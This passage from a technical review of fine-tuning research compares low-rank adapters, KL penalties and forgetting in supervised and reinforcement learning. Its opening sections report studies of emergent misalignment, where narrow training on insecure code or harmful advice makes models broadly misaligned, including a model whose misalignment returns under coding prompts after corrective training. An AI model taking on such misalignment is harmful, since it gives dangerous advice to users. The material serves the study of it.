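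The penalty also interfered with learning some harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra exercise in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Models solved 30 to 38 percent of the altered problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1 percent after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did not reduce performance on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It seems to block learning mainly when the right answers contradict what the model already does.

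In that study, mixing in 5 percent ordinary instruction data worked better than a KL penalty. In the medical case, it reduced misalignment to 1.5 percent on other topics and left it at 52.4 percent on medical questions. The researchers had selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This selection may explain why extra data worked better for them than for Azarbal and colleagues.

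### Why the broad change is easier to learn

The simplest explanation is that general misalignment needs a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that it lowers the training loss with a smaller update and is the more stable solution.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one active for every question and one active only for medical questions. A medical question is then h = (1, 1) and any other question is (1, 0). A rank-one adapter with A = (a₁, a₂) moves the output toward harmful advice by a₁ + a₂ on medical questions and by a₁ on all others. Two ways of getting a shift of 1 on medical questions are:

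- A = (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and also shifts other answers by 0.5
- A = (0, 1), which has length 1 and leaves other answers unchanged

The narrow solution requires a weight change 41 percent longer than the broad one. With B fixed and A starting at zero, training on medical questions increases both entries of A equally and so reaches the broad solution. A KL penalty on the other questions grows with a₁ and pushes training toward the narrow solution, (0, 1). Removing the penalty while the medical loss can still fall makes both entries rise equally again. At (0.3, 1.3), for example, answers to the other questions have shifted by 0.3.

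Both solutions have rank one, so the rank limit does not favour either, and full fine-tuning would follow the same path.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate during training. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Broad misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell, and no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. This fits the idea that training finds the broad solution by default, although other schedules or datasets might give different results.

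There is also direct evidence that models represent something like general misbehaviour. OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that rose much more after training on incorrect data than on correct data. Drake and Eberstadt computed the average difference between their model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. When they added this difference to the activations of a model that had not been trained on the harmful data, 2.8 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added a random direction.

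They also measured how the training loss changed along this direction before fine-tuning. The loss fell by 0.52 per unit of movement on insecure code, compared with 0.37 on secure code and almost zero in a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the rate was 0.004. They interpret this to mean that a low-rank adapter uses the existing direction as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn insecure coding separately. The evidence for the shortcut is suggestive at best, since moving along the direction also reduced the loss on secure code, about 70% as fast.

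The size of the weight change cannot be the whole explanation either. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on insecure code with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. If training reaches the broad solution because it requires a smaller weight change, a strong penalty should make that solution more likely. But misalignment on other topics stayed between 0.1 and 1.1 percent, while the share of insecure code fell from 9.9 percent to zero. In that setting, the penalty prevented the narrow learning without producing a broad change.

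Nadaf tried removing the general directions instead. He ran the same answers through an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model twice, attributing them once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted the main differences in its activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on harmful advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Restricting the weight updates in a similar way, by removing the directions from the gradients, also had no effect, with 26.6 percent of answers misaligned compared with 26.7 percent. Removing the directions from the activations also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so it did not separate that behaviour from broad misalignment.

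### Which prompts need protection

A single general direction probably doesn't explain all emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

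They also found that misalignment is weaker on prompts farther from the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each model's activations on 822 test prompts were from the average for the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and later misalignment was −0.73, using the best layer for each model. In the advice datasets, the nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer, but open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

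If misalignment is strongest near the training topic, a KL penalty has to cover prompts near that topic as well as distant ones. Azarbal and colleagues saw this in a second experiment, where a small model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user was always right. The model became more likely to agree with false statements, including ones about capital cities. Only examples involving greatest common divisors prevented it from agreeing with wrong answers to those problems.

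The usual RLHF penalty is computed on the training prompts, so it may miss the topics that need protection. The experiments on emergent misalignment used supervised training on deliberately harmful answers, and the pressure toward a broad change could be weaker or stronger in reinforcement learning.

A model that does well on the usual test questions may still be misaligned on other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. About 0.1 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt about coding was added, which resembled the original training data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were again misaligned. That model had corrective training instead of a KL penalty, but a penalty computed on ordinary questions could also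 fail to prevent misalignment on prompts that resemble the training data.

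## How much capacity reinforcement learning needs, and why it stays close to its starting point, 2025

Most of the evidence on adapters and forgetting comes from supervised training. In reinforcement learning, each sampled response usually earns a single reward. If these rewards carry little information, even a tiny adapter can store everything the model learns from them, so the rank limit does not constrain training. And if training on its own responses already keeps a model close to π0, researchers may credit the adapter with an effect that full fine-tuning also has. Experiments published in September 2025 support both possibilities.

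### Rank-one adapters in reinforcement learning

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They used a simple policy-gradient algorithm related to GRPO, with no KL penalty, and swept the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

Even rank-one adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise in the results. They also performed well over a wider range of learning rates. A test with Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set of problems gave the same result. Models trained with adapters of different ranks improved at almost the same pace as fully fine-tuned models when each used its best learning rate, and both kinds learned to backtrack and check their work.

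Schulman and colleagues say a low-rank adapter can match full fine-tuning only if it covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, which hold most of the weights, and has enough parameters to store the information in the training data. Adapters on the attention layers alone learned less, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A shortage of parameters can't explain this, because a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, although each had about 250 million parameters. Sun and colleagues adapted only the attention layers in 2023, so their choice of layers may have restrained training more than the rank did.

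Adapters had too few parameters only in supervised training on larger datasets, where low-rank adapters learned as fast as higher-rank ones at first and then fell behind.

The company has a commercial interest in these results. Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, noted that the company announced its first product, an adapter-training service called Tinker, in the same week. But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, reports the same main finding, that adapters matched full fine-tuning in both supervised and reinforcement learning when the training data were limited.

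### How many bits a reward carries

Schulman and colleagues had expected rank one to be enough because a reward carries so little information. Memorizing ordinary text takes about one bit per token, so supervised training on a 1,000-token answer can give a model up to 1,000 bits. In policy-gradient training, the model receives only a signal of whether its own answer was right, which is at most one bit.

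Schulman and colleagues' MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each. At one bit per answer, the run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter on every weight matrix of the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter would have room for about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the run's maximum. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million sampled answers, and Schulman and colleagues predict that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce that training.

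The argument behind the count is short. The update from one sampled answer is

G = S × Adv,

where S is the gradient of log π(y|x) and Adv, the advantage, is the answer's reward compared with the average. Given the training so far, S does not depend on the unknown reward function R. Everything G reveals about R therefore comes through Adv, and

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B.

I is the mutual information, or the number of bits of information G provides about R. H is the entropy of the advantage, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. With two possible values, the limit is one bit, and it is lower when the outcome is predictable. A problem that the policy solves half the time can give one bit per answer, one it solves 99 percent of the time gives about 0.08 bits, and one it never solves gives none.

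Training can move a model far from π0 even when it learns only a few bits from the reward. In the two-answer case, one bit identifies the better answer, whether training then raises that answer's probability to 0.88 or to 0.99995. G also contains the random details of the sampled answer, through S, and these move the weights even when they are unrelated to the reward. A higher learning rate enlarges the whole update without adding information. Schulman and colleagues measured reward and loss, not drift or forgetting, so their results don't show whether the adapters stayed closer to π0 than full fine-tuning did.

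### Adapters smaller than rank one

Morris and colleagues, who trained a model on school mathematics with only 13 parameters, had to design an adapter smaller than rank one to do it. Their method, TinyLoRA, sets

W = W0 + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V hold the two strongest singular directions of W0 and their singular values, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. The method thus combines the random subspaces of the intrinsic-dimension experiments with low-rank updates.

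On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76 percent. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty brought it to 91 percent with 13 parameters and 95 percent with 120. Supervised training reached only 83 and 84 percent. Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates at each size, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap. They also trained the same model on the harder MATH problems, with a very small penalty (β = 0.001):

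| Trained parameters | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All (7.6 billion) | 91.7 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training only 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 percent. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits. The GSM8K run sampled about 90,000 answers, each providing at most one bit, so the upper limit on the total information they provided was more than 400 times what the trained parameters could store.

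It is less clear what the model learned in so few bits. Its starting score on GSM8K is 76 percent in one comparison and 88.2 percent in the other, whose baseline comes from another paper. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from adjusting to the test format. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly changed its style, for example by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training.

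The TinyLoRA experiments tested only mathematics, so they don't show what happened to other abilities. TinyLoRA changes the strongest singular directions of each matrix, and in supervised training, changes to those directions contributed most to forgetting. Training very few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that other abilities are preserved.

### Learning rate and rank early in training

The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines fitted a formula to supervised sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models and got a ratio of 9.8. The ratio seemed to be nearer 15 in runs of under about 100 steps. The adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so changes in its A matrix have little effect until B has grown, and a short run needs a higher rate to make up for the slow start. The company has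 no satisfactory theory for the factor of ten. Its derivation predicts a ratio that depends on the model's width, which the experiments contradict.

The best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512 because of the scaling factor α/r. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. All the pieces start with the same random distribution, so each has the same expected change on the first step. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, whose expected value doesn't depend on the number of pieces. The early learning curves for different ranks were so close that Schulman and colleagues worried that a bug was making their code ignore the rank.

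At a given learning rate, the expected first weight change is the same at every rank, but the actual change is usually larger at lower ranks. Each piece of the change has a random part that comes from the starting values of A, and higher ranks average over more pieces, which shrinks that random part. For a matrix 4,096 entries wide, the first step under Adam moves the weights about eight times as far at rank 1 as at rank 64, although both lower the loss by about the same amount on average.

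### Less forgetting without an adapter

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with SFT and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning new tasks and retaining old abilities, which they measured on six benchmarks.

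With GRPO, scores on the older tests stayed almost level as the new-task score rose. SFT reached similar new-task scores only when scores on the older tests fell sharply, and on mathematics even a small gain came with a marked drop. The lowest learning rate tried for SFT was 0.00001, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a task small enough for hundreds of runs. A network first learned to sort pictures of clothing and to judge whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered the second question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each possible predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

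| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher values | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

A single curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. In the language models, forward KL gave a weaker but still substantial R² of 0.71. Weight change gave poor results, which suggests that limiting it is not a good way to limit forgetting, although all these figures except 0.71 come from one very small classifier.

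Rank could not predict forgetting, because every method produced full-rank updates. Models trained with GRPO therefore kept their old abilities without a low-rank change to the weights. This doesn't contradict the 2025 finding that a rank-one part of the update accounted for nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning, because rank counts even directions in which the weights barely change. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. When they trained at higher numerical precision, performance was the same and the updates were no longer sparse.

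### The closest policy that earns the reward

A task with several correct answers has many perfect policies, some much farther from π0 than others. Suppose π0 gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.4:

| Policy | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Closest perfect policy | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.51 |
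| Always the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

SFT moves the policy toward whichever answer the training data contain, even if that is the rarer one. The closest perfect policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π0 restricted to correct answers) − log p,

where p is the probability that π0 answers correctly. The first term is zero for the closest policy, so the minimum is −log p, or −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 here.

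Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, policy-gradient training without a penalty converges to this closest policy. They model training as alternating between keeping the correct answers sampled from the current policy and refitting the policy to them. The proof requires a right-or-wrong reward, a nearly exact refit each time, and policies that form an exponential family, meaning that their log-probabilities are linear in the trainable parameters apart from a normalizing term. This family must include a perfect policy. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. The proof also assumes that every answer keeps some probability, but a perfect policy gives wrong answers none, so if any answer is wrong, the proof can only describe a limit that training approaches.

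Ordinary gradient steps do not necessarily find the policy closest to π0 for a given success rate. In the three-answer case, gradient ascent on the logits favours whichever correct answer was already more likely. When the policy is right 98 percent of the time, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02. The policy is still fairly close to π0, with a reverse KL of 0.51 nats, but the minimum for that success rate is 0.42.

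Shenfeld and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether on-policy sampling keeps reinforcement learning close to its starting point. In the digit task, they trained SFT on "oracle" labels, drawn from the distribution closest to the starting model's among those that solve the task perfectly, and it forgot less than reinforcement learning did. On the science questions, they compared four objectives, which combined on-policy or off-policy sampling with training that either included or excluded wrong answers. At the same new-task score, models trained with either on-policy objective drifted less than those trained off-policy, even when the objective simply imitated the model's own correct answers.

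In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. On an arithmetic puzzle, SFT raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy on the puzzle by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task than before, even with five times as many passes through the training data.

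Their results also complicate the oracle test. In one version of SFT, they sampled answers from the starting model once and kept the correct ones. These answers come from the closest perfect distribution, as the oracle labels did, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. On the instruction task, it moved a small Llama model by 52.4 nats of forward KL, compared with 2.6 for GRPO. This is probably because repeated training on a few samples pulls the model toward those particular answers. Sampling new answers from the updated model before each pass removed most of the forgetting.

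*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to tokens that the model gives very low probability while strongly predicting another token. Such tokens are common in supervised data but rare in the model's own samples. Leaving them out of the SFT loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's tests.

### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models had already shown that full fine-tuning can work without a penalty. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training run by ByteDance and Tsinghua University that raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from near zero to 50 percent. DeepSeek had reached 47 percent with the same model. The DAPO team dropped the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of thought may have to move far from π0. The paper doesn't test this change separately from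 its others.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave another reason to drop the penalty. Unlike a reward model, a program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy drifts. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes two biases from GRPO as well. The practice has continued, as in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), whose main experiments had no penalty in either the reward or the loss.

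Reinforcement learning on hard problems may drift far from π0 even if it reaches the closest perfect policy, so the large drift expected in DAPO can be consistent with RL's Razor. The minimum distance is −log p, where p is the probability that π0 solves the problem. This is 0.69 nats for a problem that π0 solves half the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO keep the clipping that limits how far a policy moves from the one that sampled the current answers. With DAPO's limit of 28 percent, a token's probability could still rise from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in about 19 rounds of sampling. Adapter training can also make the policy being trained differ from the one that sampled the answers. Morris and colleagues sampled with the adapter merged into the weights but kept it separate during training, which gives slightly different probabilities.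 To correct for this, they weighted each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap.

The KL penalty can still be useful in on-policy training. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images scored higher on mathematics for most of training when the penalty was removed, but its score later declined. The model trained with the penalty scored consistently higher on general benchmarks.

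### Challenges to the link between drift and forgetting

Later results suggest that drift on the new task is a less reliable guide to forgetting than the digit experiment implied. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across their models, methods and datasets. GRPO produced less drift and less forgetting than SFT, but among the SFT runs, more drift did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six runs for each combination of model and task.

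Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model, although its KL from the original model was larger. They tested one 3-billion-parameter model and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the total drift included whatever SFT had already caused. They also measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task.

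Reinforcement learning can make a model forget even parts of the task it is being trained on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model kept improving on some of its mathematics training problems while getting worse at others, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell.

These exceptions weaken the case for KL as a universal predictor of forgetting, but they do not contradict the finding that on-policy training usually causes less forgetting than SFT. Adapter-based reinforcement learning is also on-policy, so its small drift may come from the sampling rather than the low rank. However, sampling alone cannot fully explain how far any particular run drifts, because Sun and colleagues' unpenalized adapter was also on-policy and drifted about six times as far as the penalized one.

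## Direct tests of rank against the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, 2026

In 2023, Sun and colleagues could not run full fine-tuning without a KL penalty, so they could not show that their adapter had replaced the penalty. Rottman and colleagues ran that comparison in 2026, using GRPO instead of PPO. A rank-16 adapter trained equally well with and without the penalty, while full fine-tuning collapsed without it. This is the most direct evidence that a rank limit can replace the penalty, but both methods used the same learning rate, which could explain the result.

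### Drift and scores at different ranks

Rottman and colleagues trained three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and presented the work at a machine learning workshop in July 2026. They applied adapters of rank 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 to every linear layer. Each run lasted 300 steps, with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.000005 and a single random seed. The penalized runs added the k3 estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, with a coefficient of β = 0.05.

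The KL from π0 rose with rank in all three models. Adapters of rank 64 and above drifted roughly ten times as far as those of rank 16 and below. Removing the KL penalty barely changed the test scores. The table gives scores averaged over the six ranks, with the score from training with the penalty first. MATH-500 contains competition problems, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

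| Model | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.4 / 49.9 | 32.2 / 32.1 | 27.4 / 26.7 | 354 / 335 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 / 68.6 | 43.2 / 43.1 | 28.2 / 29.0 | 182 / 162 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.9 / 76.9 | 65.8 / 65.7 | 30.4 / 32.6 | 123 / 115 |

The GPQA scores are all multiples of 1/198, which implies a test of 198 questions and a standard error of about 3 points for each run, so the differences between runs in that column mean little. The paper also omits the untrained models' scores, so the table can't show how much any run learned. If 300 steps of training barely changed a model's abilities, removing the penalty could have had little effect on them.

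Gemma's results suggest that the low-rank adapters learned less. Without the penalty, its GSM8K score rose at every increase in rank, from 48.2 percent at rank 4 to 52.3 percent at rank 128. With the penalty, it was 48.6 percent at rank 4 and 46.4 percent at rank 128. The standard error for one run is about 1.4 points, so chance could account for part of these differences. Still, the unpenalized policies that drifted furthest also scored best, with no sign that the extra drift did harm.

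Dropping the penalty also cut training time by about 5 to 11 percent, based on the training times Rottman and colleagues report. They put the saving at roughly 7 to 20 percent, but those figures match the average differences they give in minutes (6.8, 18.3 and 20.1).

### Full fine-tuning with and without the penalty

The comparison used four runs of Gemma-3-1B, training a rank-16 adapter and the full model each with and without the KL penalty. The reward combined correctness and proper answer formatting. Over the last 50 steps, the adapter's average reward was just below 4 in both runs. Full fine-tuning ended at 3 with the penalty and at 0 without it. Throughout training, KL was about ten times lower in the adapter runs than in the corresponding full fine-tuning runs. The penalty lowered KL only modestly with either method.

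The higher reward is the best evidence for the adapter, because a method can drift less simply by learning less. At these settings, the adapter reached a higher reward with about a tenth of the drift, and neither a weak update nor a lucky choice of stopping point obviously explains both results.

However, the settings may have favoured the adapter. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.000005, although the best rate for an adapter is usually about ten times that for full fine-tuning. If that ratio reflects how strongly each method's steps change the outputs, the adapter's steps were a tenth as large. KL grows with the square of the change under the small-step formula, so this could lower the early KL by a factor of about a hundred, which is more than the measured tenfold gap. A rate too high for full fine-tuning could also have lowered its reward, because a policy that overshoots can lose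 reward while its KL keeps growing. Full fine-tuning at 0.0000005 would have tested this explanation.

Rottman and colleagues conclude that the rank limit affected drift more than the penalty did in this test. That holds for β = 0.05, the only strength they tried. This penalty is also too weak to keep the policy close to π0 in the two-answer case. With k3 in the loss and ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, training there stops at a reverse KL of 0.58 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. A larger β would have reduced the drift of full fine-tuning and might have raised its reward above 3.

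The adapters also left the embeddings frozen, while full fine-tuning trained them. The two methods therefore differed in which layers they trained as well as in rank, and the embeddings hold about 300 million of Gemma-3-1B's 1 billion weights. A collapse in one run with one seed also may not happen again. Rottman and colleagues call their evidence preliminary for much the same reasons, listing the small models, short runs, fixed settings and single seed as limits. They claim only that adapters were stable without the penalty, not that they were superior.

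### A bound that rises with rank

The paper also proves an upper bound on drift. The proof concerns a single layer with k inputs and d yes-or-no outputs, which learns from correct labels by plain gradient descent. It involves no sampling and no reward, so it would apply equally to supervised training. The layer's logits for an input x are z = (W0 + BA)x, without the usual factor α/r. A0 and B0 are the starting values of A and B, and ΔA and ΔB are their changes after t steps. The argument runs as follows:

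1. The logits change by B0ΔA x + ΔB A0 x, plus a term ΔBΔA x that the proof drops because it is small when the learning rate η is small.
2. To first order, no output's log-probability changes by more than its logit does. If m is the largest such change, the KL is at most m eᵐ.
3. A matrix M of rank r satisfies ‖Mx‖₂ ≤ ‖M‖F‖x‖₂ ≤ √r‖M‖₂‖x‖₂. Here ‖M‖F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖M‖₂ is the largest singular value. A random input has a length of about √k, so m ≤ √(rk)(‖B0‖₂‖ΔA‖₂ + ‖A0‖₂‖ΔB‖₂).
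4. If G limits the size of the gradients, neither ΔA nor ΔB can have a norm above C(‖A0‖₂ + ‖B0‖₂), where C = η√k G t(1 + η√k G)ᵗ.
5. If A0 and B0 have random entries with variance 1, their norms are very likely at most about √r + √k and √d + √r.

The final result is

KL ≤ m eᵐ, with m = C(2√r + √d + √k)².

Step 3 doesn't need the factor √r, which Rottman and colleagues describe as the key insight. The largest singular value is the most that a matrix can lengthen any vector, so ‖Mx‖₂ ≤ ‖M‖₂‖x‖₂ at every rank, and using ‖M‖F only loosens the bound. The factor √(rk) then disappears from the last lines of the proof without explanation. Dropping √r is harmless, but √k comes from the length of the input and should have stayed. The proof also assumes a limit on the largest entry of each gradient and then applies it to the gradient's length, which can be √d times greater.

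Rank has little effect on the value of the final formula. For a layer with d = k = 2,048, (2√r + √d + √k)² grows by a factor of 1.4, from about 8,900 at rank 4 to 12,800 at rank 128, whereas the measured KL rose about tenfold. The exponential in m eᵐ can magnify the increase, but it would turn a factor of 1.4 into a factor of 10 only if the bound at rank 4 were already about 400 nats.

The bound is far higher than that. With the experiment's learning rate and G = 1, m is 2.0 after one step at rank 4, which gives a bound of 15 nats. After 300 steps, m is about 650. No policy in the two-answer case can be more than 0.69 nats from π0.

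The same reasoning gives a much smaller bound on full fine-tuning's update to this layer, m ≤ ηGtk, which is about 3.1 after 300 steps. Taken literally, the theorem therefore allows an adapter to drift further than full fine-tuning. This is because step 5 assumes two large random matrices, which amplify every update. A real adapter starts with B at zero and small values in A. Setting B0 to zero leaves (√r + √k)² in the formula, and this term also grows only 1.4-fold from rank 4 to rank 128.

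Even a tight upper bound would not show that low-rank training drifts less, because it only limits how far each policy could move. If both policies stay well below their limits, the one with the lower limit can still drift further. Rottman and colleagues present the theorem as a heuristic. They note that real models have many layers, in which early changes can compound, and that the bound becomes useless once a policy has moved far from π0.

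The measured rise in KL could also come from the scaling factor α/r. Dividing by r keeps the expected first weight change the same at every rank only if α stays fixed, and the paper does not give α for its experiments. Some developers keep α fixed, while others raise it in proportion to the rank. If α was raised this way, the expected first weight change at rank 128 would be 32 times that at rank 4, and the early KL could be about a thousand times as large. The measured tenfold rise in KL might then have little to do with the number of directions. If α was fixed, the rise is better evidence for an effect of rank itself.

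### Other comparisons of rank in reinforcement learning

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the Qwen3-8B base model using GRPO with no KL penalty on DeepMath-Hard, a set of 5,399 difficult mathematics problems. The base model had to learn the answer format along with the mathematics. They fixed α at 32 and listed a learning rate of 0.00001 for their mathematics runs.

| Weights trained | Accuracy on DeepMath-Hard (%) |
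|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 79.3 |
| Adapter, rank 4 | 79.3 |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 78.1 |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 76.2 |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 77.3 |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 73.1 |
| Adapter, rank 128 | 4.7 |
| Adapter, rank 256 | 2.3 |
| All | 77.3 |

Without a penalty, full fine-tuning did as well as the low-rank adapters, even though it has no rank limit. A low rank therefore seems unnecessary for stable unpenalized training, although the adapter rows alone would suggest that it matters. Two more seeds of full fine-tuning scored 77.7 and 64.5 percent, so none of the three runs collapsed, even at twice the learning rate that Rottman and colleagues used. The collapse they reported may depend on the much smaller Gemma model or on other details of the setup.

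The high-rank failures also look different from excessive drift. When Kazakov and Javat raised the batch size from 64 to 256, which cut one pass through the data from 674 steps to 168, the accuracy of the rank-64 adapter fell from 73.1 to 6.0 percent. Training accuracy at ranks 64, 128 and 256 stayed near the floor throughout the run. These adapters never started learning, so a penalty that holds a policy near π0 would not have helped them. Large batches may be a particular problem for adapters, since Thinking Machines had found that adapters sometimes handle them less well than full fine-tuning does, and that raising the rank doesn't fix this.

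The number of directions each adapter actually used does not explain the failures. Kazakov and Javat estimated this number with effective rank, which is lower when a few singular values dominate the update. The working rank-64 adapter at the smaller batch size had an effective rank of 13.8, which falls between the values for the failed adapters, 9.7 at rank 128 and 18.0 at rank 256. They did not tune the learning rate or α for each rank, and they note that doing so could move the point of failure.

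A smaller study did tune the learning rate separately, using 0.00003 for adapters and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. In a 2026 Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis ran GRPO 54 times on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, testing five adapter ranks from 1 to 256 and full fine-tuning on three kinds of reward, with three seeds per combination. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, accuracy on 100 unseen problems rose from about 37.5 percent to 55.0 percent at rank 1, 54.7 percent at rank 256 and 55.3 percent with full fine-tuning.

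When each method used its own learning rate, the adapter's advantage over penalized full fine-tuning did not reappear. The test could have missed a small advantage, because scores on 100 problems have an error of about 5 points. Every run included a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so the study can't show whether low rank would have sufficed without it. Rank 256 trained normally with α = 32, which makes the failures on Qwen3-8B seem specific to that setup.

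Gernitis had expected richer rewards to require higher ranks. In one set of runs, a larger model scored every token, which supplies far more information than one verdict per answer, but a rank-1 adapter still did as well as full fine-tuning, with 42.7 percent against 42.0. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) combines a sparse reward with a teacher's signal for every token and reports similar average rewards, between 0.824 and 0.844, at every rank from 8 to 128.

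However, low rank can prevent learning under some conditions. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with reinforcement learning for less than 24 hours on one GPU. Their rank-8 adapters consistently failed to learn to reason.

### What full fine-tuning lost

None of these experiments measured forgetting on tasks far from the training data. Verma (2026) gives one such comparison in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning and tested them on the AIME mathematics competition in "thinking mode", where the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

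| Model | Training | AIME score in thinking mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
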